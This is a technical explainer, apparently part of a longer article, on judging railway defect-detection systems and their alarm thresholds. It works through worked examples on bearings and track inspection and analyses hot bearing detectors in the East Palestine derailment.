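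Finding faults in flagged bearings supports the alert only if similar unflagged bearings have fewer faults. Suppose mechanics find damage in 60% of flagged bearings. The alert adds very little if they would find similar damage in 50% of unflagged bearings of the same age, but a great deal if they would find it in only 2%. The only way to know is to open some bearings that no detector flagged. Pinney and colleagues report that teardowns at Canadian National confirmed internal defects in a "significant number" of bearings flagged while merely warm. They don't give the percentage or a comparison with cool bearings, so the finding is encouraging but hard to use.

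The Amsted study also doesn't cover missed faults. Tarawneh and colleagues cite a separate count of 151 defective bearings that detectors in the United States and Canada failed to catch from 2009 to 2018, all of which led to derailments. Sensitivity can't be calculated from this count and the 40%, because they come from different years and the number of correct detections is missing. The count also excludes defective bearings that the detectors missed but mechanics replaced in time.

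### Checking only the flagged places

Amsted's workshop opened bearings that a detector had flagged. A railway that opens only flagged bearings will never discover a missed fault unless it causes an accident. In the earlier example of 1,000 bearings, the system raised 50 alerts, 16 of them correct, and missed 4 faulty bearings. If mechanics open only those 50, they find 16 faults, all flagged, so the system's sensitivity appears to be 100% when it is actually 80%. Statisticians call this verification bias. Requiring field verification of every alert, as US regulators do in their waiver for automated track inspection, improves the estimate of precision but does not correct this bias.

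The remedy is to inspect a random sample of the places without alerts. The sample has to be random because inspectors who choose their own sites will go where access is easy or where they already expect trouble. They also must not know whether the system flagged the place they are inspecting.

A railway can make the sample more efficient by inspecting a larger share of the places that almost triggered an alert, as long as it records each place's chance of being selected. Suppose 100 of the 950 unflagged bearings scored just below the threshold, and three of the four missed faults are among them. Mechanics open all 100, plus 85 drawn at random from the other 850. They will find the three faults near the threshold. The fourth has a one in ten chance of being in the sample, and if it is found it counts as ten faults, because each of the 85 stands for ten bearings. The estimate will therefore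 be either 3 or 13. Over many repetitions it averages the correct 4, but a single sample of this size is too small to give a reliable estimate.

New York's inspectors walk all 665 miles of track whether or not a phone has picked up anything, so they can find defects that the system missed. Demetrius Crichlow, president of New York City Transit, told WIRED that the technology could eventually let inspectors "spend time fixing instead of identifying" defects. If that led to fewer routine walks, the MTA would lose the findings it needs to check the system's sensitivity, and would have to inspect a sample of track regardless of what the system flagged.

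### Inspectors who know what the model said

An inspector who has been told to expect a loose bolt at a certain joint will probably check that joint more carefully than the next one. Where the evidence is borderline, such as a bolt that turns slightly under a wrench, the alert may lead the inspector to record a defect. Both effects raise the apparent precision. At places without an alert, the inspector may look less carefully and find less, which raises the apparent sensitivity too. In New York, the inspectors went to places that the system had highlighted and Sarno had labelled. That is a weak test of the system, although it is sensible for daily work because inspectors who know what to expect can bring the right tools.

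To run a blind test, a supervisor could mix 50 flagged places with 50 unflagged ones, shuffle the list and remove the scores. The inspector would record a finding for each place, with photographs and measurements, before learning which were flagged. If an alert suggests immediate danger, the railway would send someone at once rather than wait for a blind test and, if possible, have a second person examine the place without being told why.

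Having two inspectors separately examine some of the same places shows how far the ground truth can be trusted. If two experienced inspectors disagree about one place in ten, a system that agrees with either of them 90% of the time may be about as good as this test can show.

Information can also leak from the inspector to the software. In 2026, Dynamic Infrastructure tested its software on PATH, the rapid-transit railway between New York and New Jersey. The software found every defect listed in PATH's inspection reports but rated the severity differently in 14% of cases, as reported by 何 (2026) in *紐約兩大運輸機構試行AI科技 提升基建維護與營運效率*. The company had given the software several hundred images and more than a hundred pages of inspection data. If those pages included the reports it was scored against, the software could have copied the defects from them. A third person who has seen neither rating would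 need to re-examine the disputed defects before the 14% could be treated as an error rate for either the software or the inspectors.

### The same track in training and test data

Developers normally set aside part of their data to test a model. The test is unfair if the training data reveals the test answers. This problem is called data leakage, and on railways it usually happens because data from the same part appears in both the training and test sets. In the metro compressor study from Porto, for example, the model received the label for a compressor leak and was then tested on readings from moments later.

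Trains that run up and down one line create the same risk. Suppose a car passes a loose joint twice a day for 30 days, giving 60 recordings. If a developer shuffles all the recordings and holds back a fifth for testing, about 48 recordings of this joint will go into the training data and 12 into the test. The model can score well on the 12 by recognising the place, perhaps from the echo of a tunnel, without learning what a loose joint sounds like. It would then fail to detect a joint that later works loose somewhere else.

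How to split the data into training and test sets depends on how the railway will use the model. If the model will monitor the same line in future, the test data should come from a later period than the training data and contain defects that developed after training ended. If the railway wants to use the model on other lines or fleets, the test data should come from whole lines or vehicles left out of training. To support a claim that the model "works across the network", the test data should meet both conditions. The MTA and Google have not stated how they split the data behind the 92% figure.

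Trying many models on the same test data leaks information more subtly. Imagine 200 models that each have a true sensitivity of 80%, all tested on the same 50 defects. On average, three or four of them will find at least 46 defects (92%) by luck alone. A developer who picked the best model and reported its score would overstate its sensitivity. Nothing suggests that Google did this with its 200 or so models, which may have handled different defects or worked together. Developers can avoid this problem by choosing the model and its threshold on one set of data, then testing that choice once on another set that nobody has used.

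### Repairs that remove the evidence

If a railway removes a bearing because of an alert, nobody will learn whether it would have burned off 50 miles later or run for another ten years. Acting on more alerts therefore leaves the railway with less evidence about whether they were right.

Counting every removed bearing as a prevented failure credits the system for its false alarms, while counting every bearing that didn't fail as a false alarm would give a perfect system a score of zero. If the training data for the next model list a repaired part as "did not fail", that model can learn that the part's warning signs are harmless. Analysts should instead mark the part's history as cut short on the day of the repair. Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with the time until an event, has standard methods for such records. However, these methods assume that parts were not removed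 for looking worse than others with similar readings, and railways usually remove parts for that reason.

Preserving evidence before the repair destroys it helps more. A crew can measure and photograph the track before correcting it, and a workshop can grade the damage in a bearing on a fixed scale instead of writing "defective". To find out whether damage of a given grade leads to failure, engineers can run some of the removed parts until they fail, away from ordinary traffic. Pinney and colleagues describe such a test, in which engineers at a Colorado test centre ran a defective bearing to burn-off. The results indicated that a warming trend might be detectable early in the bearing's deterioration.

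Ordinary operation sometimes shows whether a prediction was right. Canadian National began tracking a bearing when its reading reached about half the usual alarm level, and let the train keep going. In one case Pinney and colleagues describe, a bearing became suspect at one detector, grew hotter at the following ones and triggered a compulsory stop. Inspectors found it extremely hot. The railway could confirm that the early warning was correct only because it had not stopped the train at once. Waiting is acceptable when later detectors will catch the bearing in time, but with a cracked rail there may be no second warning.

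A railway can also compare groups of depots or lines instead of individual parts. It can introduce the system at a randomly chosen half of them, add the rest a year later, and compare failures between the two halves during that year. Canadian National had fewer hot-bearing alarms and burned-off axle ends per 2.5 million axles scanned after it began tracking warm bearings in 1997. This before-and-after comparison is useful evidence about the whole programme, but better bearings or different traffic could explain part of the fall.

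### How many clean cases are enough

Suppose the railway avoids all these traps, examines a random sample of places and finds no errors. The error rate still might not be zero. If the true error rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of getting through *n* cases without an error is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

To find the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set this chance to 5%:

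(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*. So *np* ≈ 3, and

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Under the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 3/*n* after *n* independent cases without an error. If the true rate were higher, a run of *n* cases without an error would happen less than one time in twenty. The earlier figure of 299 failures needed to show 99% sensitivity follows from the same calculation, since 3/299 is about 1%.

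Suppose mechanics open 200 of the example's 950 unflagged bearings at random and find no faults. They can conclude that at most about 1.5% of the unflagged bearings are faulty, or 14 of the 950. The exact limit is 12, because 200 is a sizeable part of 950. Sensitivity could therefore be as low as 57%, with 16 faults caught and 12 missed. If four faults were missed, as in the example, a random sample of 200 would contain none of them 39% of the time.

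Showing that an error rate is below 0.01%, or one in 10,000, takes about 3/0.0001 = 30,000 cases without an error. If there is one error, it takes about 47,000 cases. A thousand cases without an error would be almost no evidence that the rate is this low, because a system with ten times that error rate would produce the same result more than a third of the time.

The number of bearings mechanics must examine depends on whether a case means an unflagged bearing or a faulty one. In the example, 4 of the 950 unflagged bearings are faulty, which is 0.4%, but those 4 are 20% of all the faulty bearings. To show that fewer than one unflagged bearing in 10,000 is faulty, mechanics have to open 30,000 unflagged bearings. Showing that the system misses fewer than one fault in 10,000 requires 30,000 faulty bearings, and mechanics would have to examine 1.5 million bearings to find that many if 2% are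 faulty. A supplier who reports 30,000 error-free readings from sound bearings has not shown that either rate is below one in 10,000.

The cases must also be independent, so 60 recordings of one loose joint count as one case. If the people checking find only 90% of the faults, 30,000 clean examinations count as only about 27,000, and the railway needs about 33,000. At 100 places a day, that takes eleven months of daily work. The model has to stay the same during that time, because evidence about one version doesn't automatically apply to the next. A system that keeps retraining on inspectors' findings, as TrackInspect did, would have to stop retraining until the test ended.

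## The trade between false alarms and missed faults

The same model makes different errors depending on where the railway sets the threshold. In the earlier invented example of 1,000 bearings, 20 of them faulty, the system caught 16 faults and raised 34 false alarms. The table adds results for the same bearings at a higher and a lower threshold.

| Threshold | Faults caught | Faults missed | False alarms | Precision | Accuracy |
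|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 10 | 10 | 5 | 67% | 98.5% |
| Middle | 16 | 4 | 34 | 32% | 96.2% |
| Low | 19 | 1 | 131 | 13% | 86.8% |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle catches six more faults and adds 29 false alarms, about five per extra fault. Lowering it again, from middle to low, catches three more faults and adds 97 false alarms, about 32 per extra fault. The last few faults bring more false alarms because their readings are very similar to those of sound bearings.

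Accuracy is highest at the threshold that misses half the faults, because accuracy gives equal weight to a missed fault and an unnecessary inspection, and there are 49 sound bearings for every faulty one. Yet it is the most commonly reported measure, used in 42 of the 68 studies covered by *Deep Learning for Anomaly Detection in Railway Systems* (2026). Fewer than 8% of the studies report the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises how precision changes as a lower threshold catches more faults. Only two weight the two kinds of error by their cost.

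### Precision and the base rate

Precision depends on three quantities: the sensitivity *s*, the base rate *b*, and the false-alarm rate *f*, which is the share of sound parts that the system flags. Of all the parts examined, a share *sb* are faulty and flagged, and a share *f*(1 − *b*) are sound and flagged. So

precision = *sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

At the middle threshold, *s* is 0.8, *b* is 0.02 and *f* is 34/980, or about 0.035. The formula gives a precision of 0.016/(0.016 + 0.034), or 32%. If only one bearing in 1,000 were faulty, the same system would have a precision of 2.3%. If one in 100,000 were faulty, the system would have to flag no more than about one sound bearing in 125,000 for at least half its alerts to be correct.

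*Sophisticated Alarming Potential of Hot Box Detectors* (Cummings and Tournay, 2003) shows the same effect with real algorithms. Its figures are out of date because North American railroads have since changed their detectors and rules, but few comparisons give both kinds of error so clearly. Cummings and Tournay, who worked at Transportation Technology Center, Inc. (TTCI), a research subsidiary of the Association of American Railroads, compared two algorithms that railroads used to find bearings that were unusually warm but not yet hot enough to stop the train. Algorithm A compared each bearing with selected others on the same train. Algorithm B looked for temperatures far outside the train's normal spread.

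One railroad told TTCI whenever it removed a suspect bearing from service. TTCI traced 20 of these bearings, each from a different train, back through 5 to 74 detectors. It also collected the readings for every other bearing on those trains, which gave 409 detector reports in total. TTCI also tested its own algorithm, with one cut-off chosen to match A's sensitivity and another to match B's. The table gives the average number of bearings flagged at each detector, per train of 1,000 bearings.

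| Algorithm | Suspect, one detector | Non-suspect, one detector | Suspect, two in five | Non-suspect, two in five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| TTCI's, matched to A | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| B | 0.51 | 2.04 | 0.60 | 1.64 |
| TTCI's, matched to B | 0.51 | 0.96 | 0.56 | 0.50 |

Each train had one suspect bearing, so A flagged it at 34% of detectors and B at 51%. On these trains, A's precision at a single detector was 60% and B's was 20%.

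Most trains have no suspect bearings. Suppose, for illustration, that one bearing in 100,000 is suspect, which is one suspect bearing per 100 trains of this size. When those 100 trains pass a detector, A produces on average 0.34 correct flags and 23 false ones, a precision of about 1.5%. B produces 0.51 correct flags and 204 false ones, a precision of 0.25%. Replacing A with B would add more than 1,000 false flags for each extra correct one.

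Moving a threshold reduces one type of error only by increasing the other, but using the data better can reduce one without affecting the other. TTCI's algorithm used the temperature pattern of the whole train to remove much of the effect of weather, speed and load. At a single detector, it raised 26% fewer false flags than A and 53% fewer than B, with the same sensitivity. These figures probably overstate the gains, because TTCI appears to have chosen the cut-offs using the same 20 bearings it used for the comparison.

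The 409 reports also cover only 20 suspect bearings, and the one with 74 reports counts almost 15 times as much as one with five. A bearing is "suspect" if the railroad removed it, whether or not a workshop later found damage. If the railroad left a faulty bearing in service, any flag on it counts as a false alarm.

### Combining several readings

The right-hand columns of the table show results for a rule that flags a bearing only if at least two of its five most recent readings exceeded the limit. One freak reading no longer causes a flag, and a bearing that was warm at two recent detectors stays flagged even if it looks normal at the next. For TTCI's algorithm matched to A, the rule raised correct flags by about 15% and cut false ones by about a third. However, the first flag comes at least one detector later, so railroads used such rules alongside the ordinary hot-bearing alarm, which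 still stopped the train after a single very high reading.

The gain was much smaller than independent readings would have produced. A bearing with a 34% chance of exceeding the limit at each detector would exceed it in at least two of five readings about 55% of the time, but A's actual rate was only 37%. For B, the expected rate was 82% and the actual rate was 60%. The gap was even larger for false flags. If errors were independent, two on the same sound bearing would be so rare that A would raise about one false flag per 2,000 trains at each detector. It actually raised about one per four trains, the same as without the rule. The same bearings must therefore have read hot repeatedly, perhaps because a brake was dragging beside them or they had unconfirmed faults.

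Most of the missed readings came early in a bearing's deterioration. In the last five readings before the railroad removed a bearing, the two-in-five rule flagged 95% of suspect bearings with A and all of them with B. These results are encouraging, but the railroad had already noticed all 20 suspect bearings, so the test left out any bearing that failed without first becoming noticeably warm.

Results in service suggest that combining readings can reduce both false alarms and missed faults. One railroad told TTCI that after it began tracking warm bearings, the yearly number of burned-off axle ends fell by two-thirds and hot-bearing alarms fell by a third, though other changes may have contributed. After the 2023 East Palestine derailment, the large US railroads adopted a common rule for following temperature trends, drawing on an analysis of 150 of their algorithms, according to Trains' *FRA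 encourages railroads to make better use of hot bearing detector data*.

Suppliers sometimes argue that a modest sensor is good enough because it examines each part many times. If a sensor misses a fault with probability *m* at each reading, and the misses are independent, the chance of missing it *k* times in a row is

*m*ᵏ

A sensor that misses 20% of faults on each pass would then miss only 0.2³, or 0.8%, after three passes. But repeated misses by one sensor usually have the same cause. An infrared detector can't find a crack that produces no heat, however many times the wheel passes. If a share *c* of faults are invisible to the sensor, and it misses each of the others with probability *q* per reading, the share missed after *k* readings is

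*c* + (1 − *c*)*q*ᵏ

Suppose a sensor can't detect 10% of faults at all and misses one in nine of the rest on each pass. It misses 20% of faults on a single pass and 10.1% after three, and more passes can't bring the figure below 10%. A sensor with an independent 20% chance of missing each fault on every pass would miss only 0.8% after three. A trial that reports only single-pass sensitivity can't distinguish between the two sensors.

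A Dutch study found many such invisible faults. In *Early Warnings for failing Train Axle Bearings based on Temperature* (2017), Peters applied a set of rules to two years of readings from 131 trains of one type at Netherlands Railways. For slowly warming bearings, the lowest alarm level required a bearing to stand out from the others on its train in at least ten readings within 30 days, and the next level required twice as many. The rules warned of six of 11 bearing failures one to three months before the existing checks found them. Peters examined the data for the other five and judged that no rule could have detected them. Mechanics or train drivers had found all five, and Peters concluded that the sensors could not yet replace human inspection.

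Additional sensors of the same kind can fail together too. In November 2025, a passenger train hit a landslip near Shap in north-west England and derailed, causing four minor injuries. RAIB's *Urgent Safety Advice 01/2025* (2025) describes a row of movement sensors, 2 metres apart, along the foot of the slope. About four hours before the accident, the nearest sensors began to record slight movement, but for two hours it stayed below the 10 mm needed for the lowest alert. Then the slope gave way, tipping over the two sensors in its path and burying them, which blocked their radio signals. The system was not yet in operational use, so no alert would have reached the control centre in any case. But multiplying the two sensors' chances of failure would have greatly understated the risk of losing both, because the landslip they were there to detect disabled them together.

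### Filtering out false track alarms

A railway can also keep its existing alarms and use a second model to discard those that look false. In *False alarm reduction in railway track quality inspections using machine learning* (2024), Durazo-Cardenas, Namoano and colleagues tried to improve on the alarms from Britain's New Measurement Train. The train measures track geometry at up to 125 mph, and software compares the measurements with fixed limits for each eighth of a mile. The study, for a conference of the Prognostics and Health Management (PHM) Society, used data from 33 days in 2016 and 2017 on the line between Southampton and London Waterloo.

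Recorded positions could be wrong by up to 100 metres, so the researchers first aligned the runs with each other. They also filled in missing values, and took the type and place of each fault from inspection reports and maintenance logs. They used 60% of 300 data files for training, 20% for tuning and 20% for testing. The last column of the table shows how many real faults each method would miss, calculated from its sensitivity.

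| Method | Precision | Sensitivity | Lost per 1,000 real faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed limits | 59.8% | 53.8% | 462 |
| Convolutional neural network | 97.8% | 97.7% | 23 |
| Random forest | 93.6% | 95.2% | 48 |
| Nearest neighbours | 97.6% | 90.4% | 96 |
| Clustering | 100% | 88.6% | 114 |
| Support vector machine | 100% | 88.0% | 120 |

Of the five machine-learning methods, the two with perfect precision miss the most real faults. Used as a filter, the support vector machine would suppress about 12% of true alarms and the neural network about 2.3%. A filter can't recover faults that the original alarms missed, so the overall sensitivity is the product of the two sensitivities. If the original alarms catch 80% of faults and the filter keeps 88% of those, the combined system catches about 70%.

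However, it is doubtful whether these models can recognise a false alarm. The detailed results for the neural network cover 2,500 test cases, all from five kinds of track fault. With no category for sound track, the network was not tested on whether a fault was there at all, and its 55 errors were all confusions between one fault and another. The researchers also divided the data by file, so recordings of the same stretch of line could appear in both the training and test data. The study's claimed 38% improvement in false alarms is just the difference between precisions of 97.8% and 59.8%. A fair test would use several hundred alarms that inspectors had already checked, including false ones, from a line not used in training.

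### What false alarms cost

The harm a false alarm does depends on how the railway responds. If a technician looks at a temperature chart for a minute and decides to wait for the next detector, the harm is trivial. Stopping a freight train on a busy main line can delay every train behind it. Pinney and colleagues credited hot bearing detectors with helping to prevent derailments, but found that the detectors had also contributed significantly to train delays. On British track, a geometry alarm can lead to a speed restriction as low as 20 mph or a line closure. The railway may also send a crew to check the track, so a false alarm can put people in danger from passing trains.

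Railways can make false alarms less disruptive by allowing more time to respond. Netherlands Railways found that with five days' notice, its control centre could always find a time to withdraw a train without disrupting the service. Network Rail handles less urgent remote-monitoring alerts through normal work planning, and has a separate procedure for arranging track access after an alarm.

False alarms can make people stop believing alarms, and this effect is the hardest to measure. In June 2009, a Washington Metro train ran into a stopped train that a faulty track circuit had failed to detect. The circuit had missed almost every train for five days. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the control room received about 8,000 track-circuit alarms a week, or one every 76 seconds. Roughly 100 of the system's 3,000 circuits caused most of them. The NTSB concluded from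 this volume, without measuring the effect, that the alarms "would have thoroughly desensitized" the controllers. The software also cleared these alarms after a minute if nobody acknowledged them, so even a controller who took every alarm seriously could have missed the pattern.

Laboratory experiments provide more direct evidence. In *Human Probability Matching Behavior In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (1995), 138 students worked on a demanding task while alarms went off, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students responded to roughly the share of alarms they expected to be true. Someone who does this when 25% of alarms are true will ignore three out of four real faults, unless they can tell which alarms are real.

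Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, ran four experiments with 256 participants in a simulated chemical plant. When participants could not check alarms and at most half the alarms were true, 16 of 35 ignored more than nine alarms in ten. In a second experiment, where participants could check an alarm against the raw data in about eight seconds, they ignored far fewer. For railways, this suggests displaying the readings behind an alert, such as the last five temperatures, so that staff can judge it quickly. But the effect also depended on how busy participants were with other tasks, and control-room staff are often busy.

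These results may exaggerate the problem on railways. Participants in the 2014 study lost the same two points for missing a fault as for responding to a false alarm, so ignoring unreliable alarms was often the best strategy. Signallers and train drivers know that a missed fault can kill people, and rules usually require them to respond to alarms. Evidence from other fields is mixed. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review of hospital research, found mainly negative effects in 30 of 48 studies of alerts, and in some of those studies staff ignored or switched off alarms. But *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* cites simulator studies in which drivers followed collision warnings about equally often despite different false-alarm rates.

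Staff can also misjudge alarms when there are few of them. Dadashi, Wilson and colleagues (2016), in *Alarm handling for health monitoring*, watched operators in a London control room for railway electricity for 18 hours and saw only 22 alarms. Testing or maintenance had caused half of them, and the operators were expecting those. Operators described occasions when they had attributed a real fault to engineering work in the same area. A control room can reduce this risk by marking the alarms it expects from planned work, so that the others stand out.

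A lower threshold can leave more faults unrepaired if the extra false alarms lead staff to ignore more alerts. Under the two-in-five rule, B flagged 60% of suspect bearings and A flagged 37%. Suppose staff act on 90% of A's flags but only half of B's, because B raises so many more false ones. They would then act on about 33% of suspect bearings using A and 30% using B. These response rates are invented, but a railway could measure its own by recording what staff do after each alert.

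A missed fault, however, may lead to a derailment with dangerous goods on board. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* explains that designers usually set thresholds very low because they fear such misses, and that most of the resulting alarms are false. A low threshold is reasonable if responding to an alarm is cheap or if nothing else will catch the fault in time. At a precision of 1.5%, a railroad that stopped a train for every alarm would make about 68 unnecessary stops for each suspect bearing. Those stops might be worthwhile if the bearing would otherwise burn off before the next detector. If three more detectors lie ahead and the bearing is warming slowly, it would be better to keep monitoring it and repair it at the next yard.

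### Figures that belong together

One formula links sensitivity, false-alarm rate, base rate and precision, so any three determine the fourth. With fewer than three, a buyer can't work out how many alerts will be wrong. For example, a supplier might report 90% sensitivity and 90% precision from a test in which half the parts were faulty. That implies a false-alarm rate of 10%. On a fleet where one part in 1,000 is faulty, the same system would have a precision of 0.9%.

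*Deep Learning for Anomaly Detection in Railway Systems* proposes that studies report at least the F-measure, the area under the precision-recall curve and, for safety-critical uses, the share of faults missed. It also recommends reporting processing time and, where possible, a score weighted by the cost of each error. Reporting these measures would be clearly better than reporting accuracy. But the F-measure and the area under the curve both change with the base rate, and the area under the curve also averages over thresholds that a railway would never use.

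It is more informative to report raw counts at the threshold the railway will use: faults caught, faults missed, false alarms, and sound parts examined. The evaluation should also state the number of separate faults, the minimum lead time for a fault to count as caught, and how the evaluators looked for missed faults. It should give false alarms per week or per 1,000 trains, because a rate that sounds small, such as 0.2%, can still mean two alerts on every train.

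Peters' study comes close to this standard. From 60 million temperature readings, the rules produced seven alarms, of which six were correct, and missed five failures. That gives a sensitivity of 55%, a precision of 86%, and one false alarm in 262 train-years. Peters also discloses, but leaves out of the results, two more bearings that failed on trains that had not passed a detector for over three weeks. Including them lowers sensitivity to 46%, which is a fairer estimate for a railway that wants to know how many failures the whole system will catch. With only 11 failures in the main results, the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 23% to 83%. The rules may also do worse on other types of train. In early trials on other types, they raised relatively more alarms, and hardly any of the flagged bearings proved defective.

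## Overheated wheel bearings and the choice of alarm temperature

A hot bearing detector gives a single temperature reading, and the railroad chooses the temperature at which a train must stop. That threshold sets the balance between false alarms and missed faults. The derailment at East Palestine, Ohio, on 3 February 2023 showed that the choice of threshold can matter little when a bearing overheats between two detectors.

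### From a damaged surface to a broken axle

A freight wagon's wheel bearing has an outer ring that stays still, inner rings that turn with the axle, and greased steel rollers between them. Damage often starts small, when metal flakes off a running surface (spalling), water gets in and etches the steel, or a ring works loose. Walker, Cline and colleagues (2007), in *Acoustic Bearing Detectors and Bearing Failures*, cite a classification of hot bearings by TTCI, where they worked. Water etching accounted for 22.1%, looseness for 21.8% and fatigue spalling for 13.3%. TTCI listed another 12.3% as "bearing destroyed".

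The last stage is much faster. According to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Accident Investigation Summary Report* (2024) on East Palestine, the bearing's internal parts rub together, producing heat that breaks down the lubricant. This causes more friction, until the moving parts seize. The axle then overheats, the section inside the bearing fails, and the bogie loses its support.

Temperature is a late sign because a bearing can run for a long time with surface damage while the grease still works. Walker and colleagues report that most of the defects found by early acoustic detectors, which pick up the sound of damaged bearings, could have been left until the axle was removed for some other reason. At East Palestine, the train derailed only 67 minutes after an unremarkable temperature reading.

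### How an infrared detector measures a bearing

The detector's sensor sits beside the rail and collects infrared radiation from a small patch of each passing bearing. The system converts this into a temperature and subtracts the air temperature, so that hot weather doesn't set off alarms. A bearing in good condition typically runs 20 to 25°F hotter than the surrounding air, according to the Federal Railroad Administration, the US rail safety regulator.

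The temperature reading depends heavily on where the sensor points. The sensor usually views a patch 1 to 1½ inches across, 7¼ inches from the rail, at an angle of 45 degrees. Engineers chose this position decades ago, when wagon frames blocked other lines of sight and the electronics were slower. On some bearings the patch falls on the edge, where a seal or end cap may be cooler than the bearing itself.

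In 2013, TTCI tested 16 arrangements of sensor and aim on its track in Colorado. *Evaluation of Hot Bearing Detector Technology Used to Identify Bearing Temperatures* (Cline, Bonetto and Sultana, 2014) describes more than 70 passes by wagons with thermometers fixed to the outer rings of their bearings. Some bearings were new and others badly worn. On two of the four bearing sizes, a standard detector read too low on average, with widely scattered readings. The researchers scored each arrangement from 1 (best) to 5, and the three arrangements in ordinary use all scored 5 on both of those sizes. Sensors aimed straight up, closer to the middle of the bearing, mostly scored between 1 and 3.

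Detectors can also read too high. A seal can run hotter than the bearing, and dust may change how strongly a surface radiates. Some systems measure the ambient temperature from another object in view, but on certain wagons the sensor is exposed to clear sky instead and returns a large negative value. If the air is at 50°F and a healthy bearing is at 80°F, the correct reading is 30°F above ambient. With a false ambient temperature of −100°F, the reading would be 180°F above ambient.

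Correcting the sensor's aim can therefore reduce both missed faults and false alarms, which moving the alarm threshold cannot do. Cline and colleagues expected better accuracy to reduce the number of non-verified bearings, in which the workshop finds no fault. Their results describe equipment from 2013, and some suppliers did not test a vertical sensor. Even a perfect sensor measures only the outside of the bearing, and heat from a fire inside takes time to reach the surface, as Fortune (2024) noted in its report on the NTSB's findings.

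### The derailment at East Palestine

Norfolk Southern, one of the six largest North American freight railroads, was running train 32N east across Ohio. The train had 149 cars, was 9,309 feet long and was travelling below its 50 mph limit. In the last 120 miles it passed 11 hot bearing detectors. The first nine recorded one bearing on the 23rd car at 21 to 44°F above ambient temperature. The table starts with the ninth detector.

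| Time (pm) | Place | Reading above ambient | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7:47 | Sebring | 38°F (21°C) | No alert |
| 8:13 | Salem | 103°F (57°C) | Non-critical alert to a remote desk; a security camera filmed fire and sparks from the bearing |
| 8:46 | New Waterford | No detector | Another security camera filmed the bearing glowing |
| 8:52 | East Palestine | 253°F (141°C) | Alarm to the crew |
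| 8:54 | East Palestine | | Derailment |

The cameras belonged to other people, and the railroad had no access to the footage before the derailment. At East Palestine, the detector recorded the overheated bearing at 8:52:45 and broadcast an alarm to the crew at 8:53:19. The bearing failed before 8:54, and the train's emergency brakes came on at 8:54:23, 64 seconds after the alarm. According to NTSB (2024), the engineer was already slowing for a red signal, and cab recordings confirmed that the crew were alert and responded appropriately. Thirty-eight cars derailed, and three tank cars broke open and fuelled a fire. Three days later, a contractor deliberately released and burned the vinyl chloride in five other tank cars.

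Norfolk Southern's system had several kinds of alert, but only a reading more than 200°F above ambient went straight to the crew.

| Alert | Trigger | Who received it | Triggered at Salem? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | More than 200°F above ambient | Crew and desk | No |
| Warm | More than 170°F, up to 200°F | Desk | No |
| Differential | 115°F hotter than the other bearing on the axle | Desk | No |
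| Repeated warming (code 853) | Several detectors show the bearing trending hot | Desk, which had to arrange an inspection | No |
| Spike (code 953) | One reading shows the bearing starting to run hot | Desk, with no inspection required | Yes |

The differential alert could not have triggered at Salem. The bearing was 103°F above the air temperature, so it could have been 115°F hotter than its partner only if the partner was colder than the air.

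One analyst staffed the desk, working a 12-hour shift from home and watching alerts from the whole network. At 8:13 the analyst was dealing with absolute alerts on three other trains and did not notice the one from Salem. The procedures required the analyst to monitor such a bearing, talk to the crew and email the operations centre, but they set no deadline and had no step for passing the alert to someone else if the analyst did not respond. They also did not require the train to stop, so it might have continued even if the analyst had noticed the alert.

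The detectors produced a correct alert with 41 minutes of lead time, but the railroad had no rule requiring the train to stop in response. The Federal Railroad Administration concluded that if the crew had been required to stop and inspect the train after the spike alert, they might have found the failing bearing. The agency also named the desk's staffing as a possible contributing factor.

### Whether the Salem reading was right

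The regulator, the railroad and the manufacturer tested the detectors at Sebring, Salem and East Palestine and found them working as intended. But according to Salem News' *NTSB draft report concludes hot wheel bearing caused derailment, vent-and-burn unnecessary* (2024), an NTSB investigator said that fire is hotter than 103°F above ambient, so the Salem detector should in theory have shown a critical reading.

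These findings are compatible because a sensor that measures a known heat source correctly in a calibration test may still read low on a bearing if it points at a cooler part or if the heat hasn't reached the surface. NTSB's *Failed Wheel Bearing Caused Norfolk Southern Train Derailment in East Palestine, Ohio* (2024) attributes the lack of adequate warning to the difficulty of measuring the temperature inside a bearing, combined with the railroad's procedures and the spacing between detectors.

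The detector at Salem measured 103°F, below the existing absolute-alarm threshold of 200°F. The railroad would have needed a threshold below 103°F to trigger an absolute alarm there. Such a low threshold might be practical if sound bearings almost never get that warm, but train 32N alone had about 1,200 bearings, assuming four axles per car, so even a tiny false-alarm rate per bearing would stop a lot of trains.

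### Alarm temperature and detector spacing

After the derailment, the six largest freight railroads agreed to stop a train for any bearing more than 170°F above ambient temperature and to install detectors an average of 15 miles apart, according to Fortune. For Norfolk Southern, this lowered by 30°F the temperature at which it reliably stops a train.

Fortune judged that neither measure was likely to have changed the outcome. This is clearly right about the alarm temperature, because no detector recorded a bearing temperature between 103°F and 253°F. A threshold of 170°F would have given the crew the same alarm in the same minute.

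A rough calculation shows when the new standard would help. The reading rose by 150°F in the 19.2 miles between Salem and East Palestine, or 7.8°F per mile. If it rose steadily, it passed 170°F about 8.6 miles after Salem and 200°F after 12.4 miles. The bearing failed 19.5 miles after Salem. A detector with a threshold of 170°F could therefore have raised an alarm anywhere in the last 10.9 miles before the failure, but one with a threshold of 200°F only in the last 7.1 miles.

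Suppose the train needs two miles to stop, and a bearing is equally likely to start overheating at any point between detectors. The chance that a bearing like this one passes a detector in time is then:

| Threshold above ambient | Detectors 19.2 miles apart | Detectors 15 miles apart |
|---|---|---|
| 200°F | 26% | 34% |
| 170°F | 46% | 60% |

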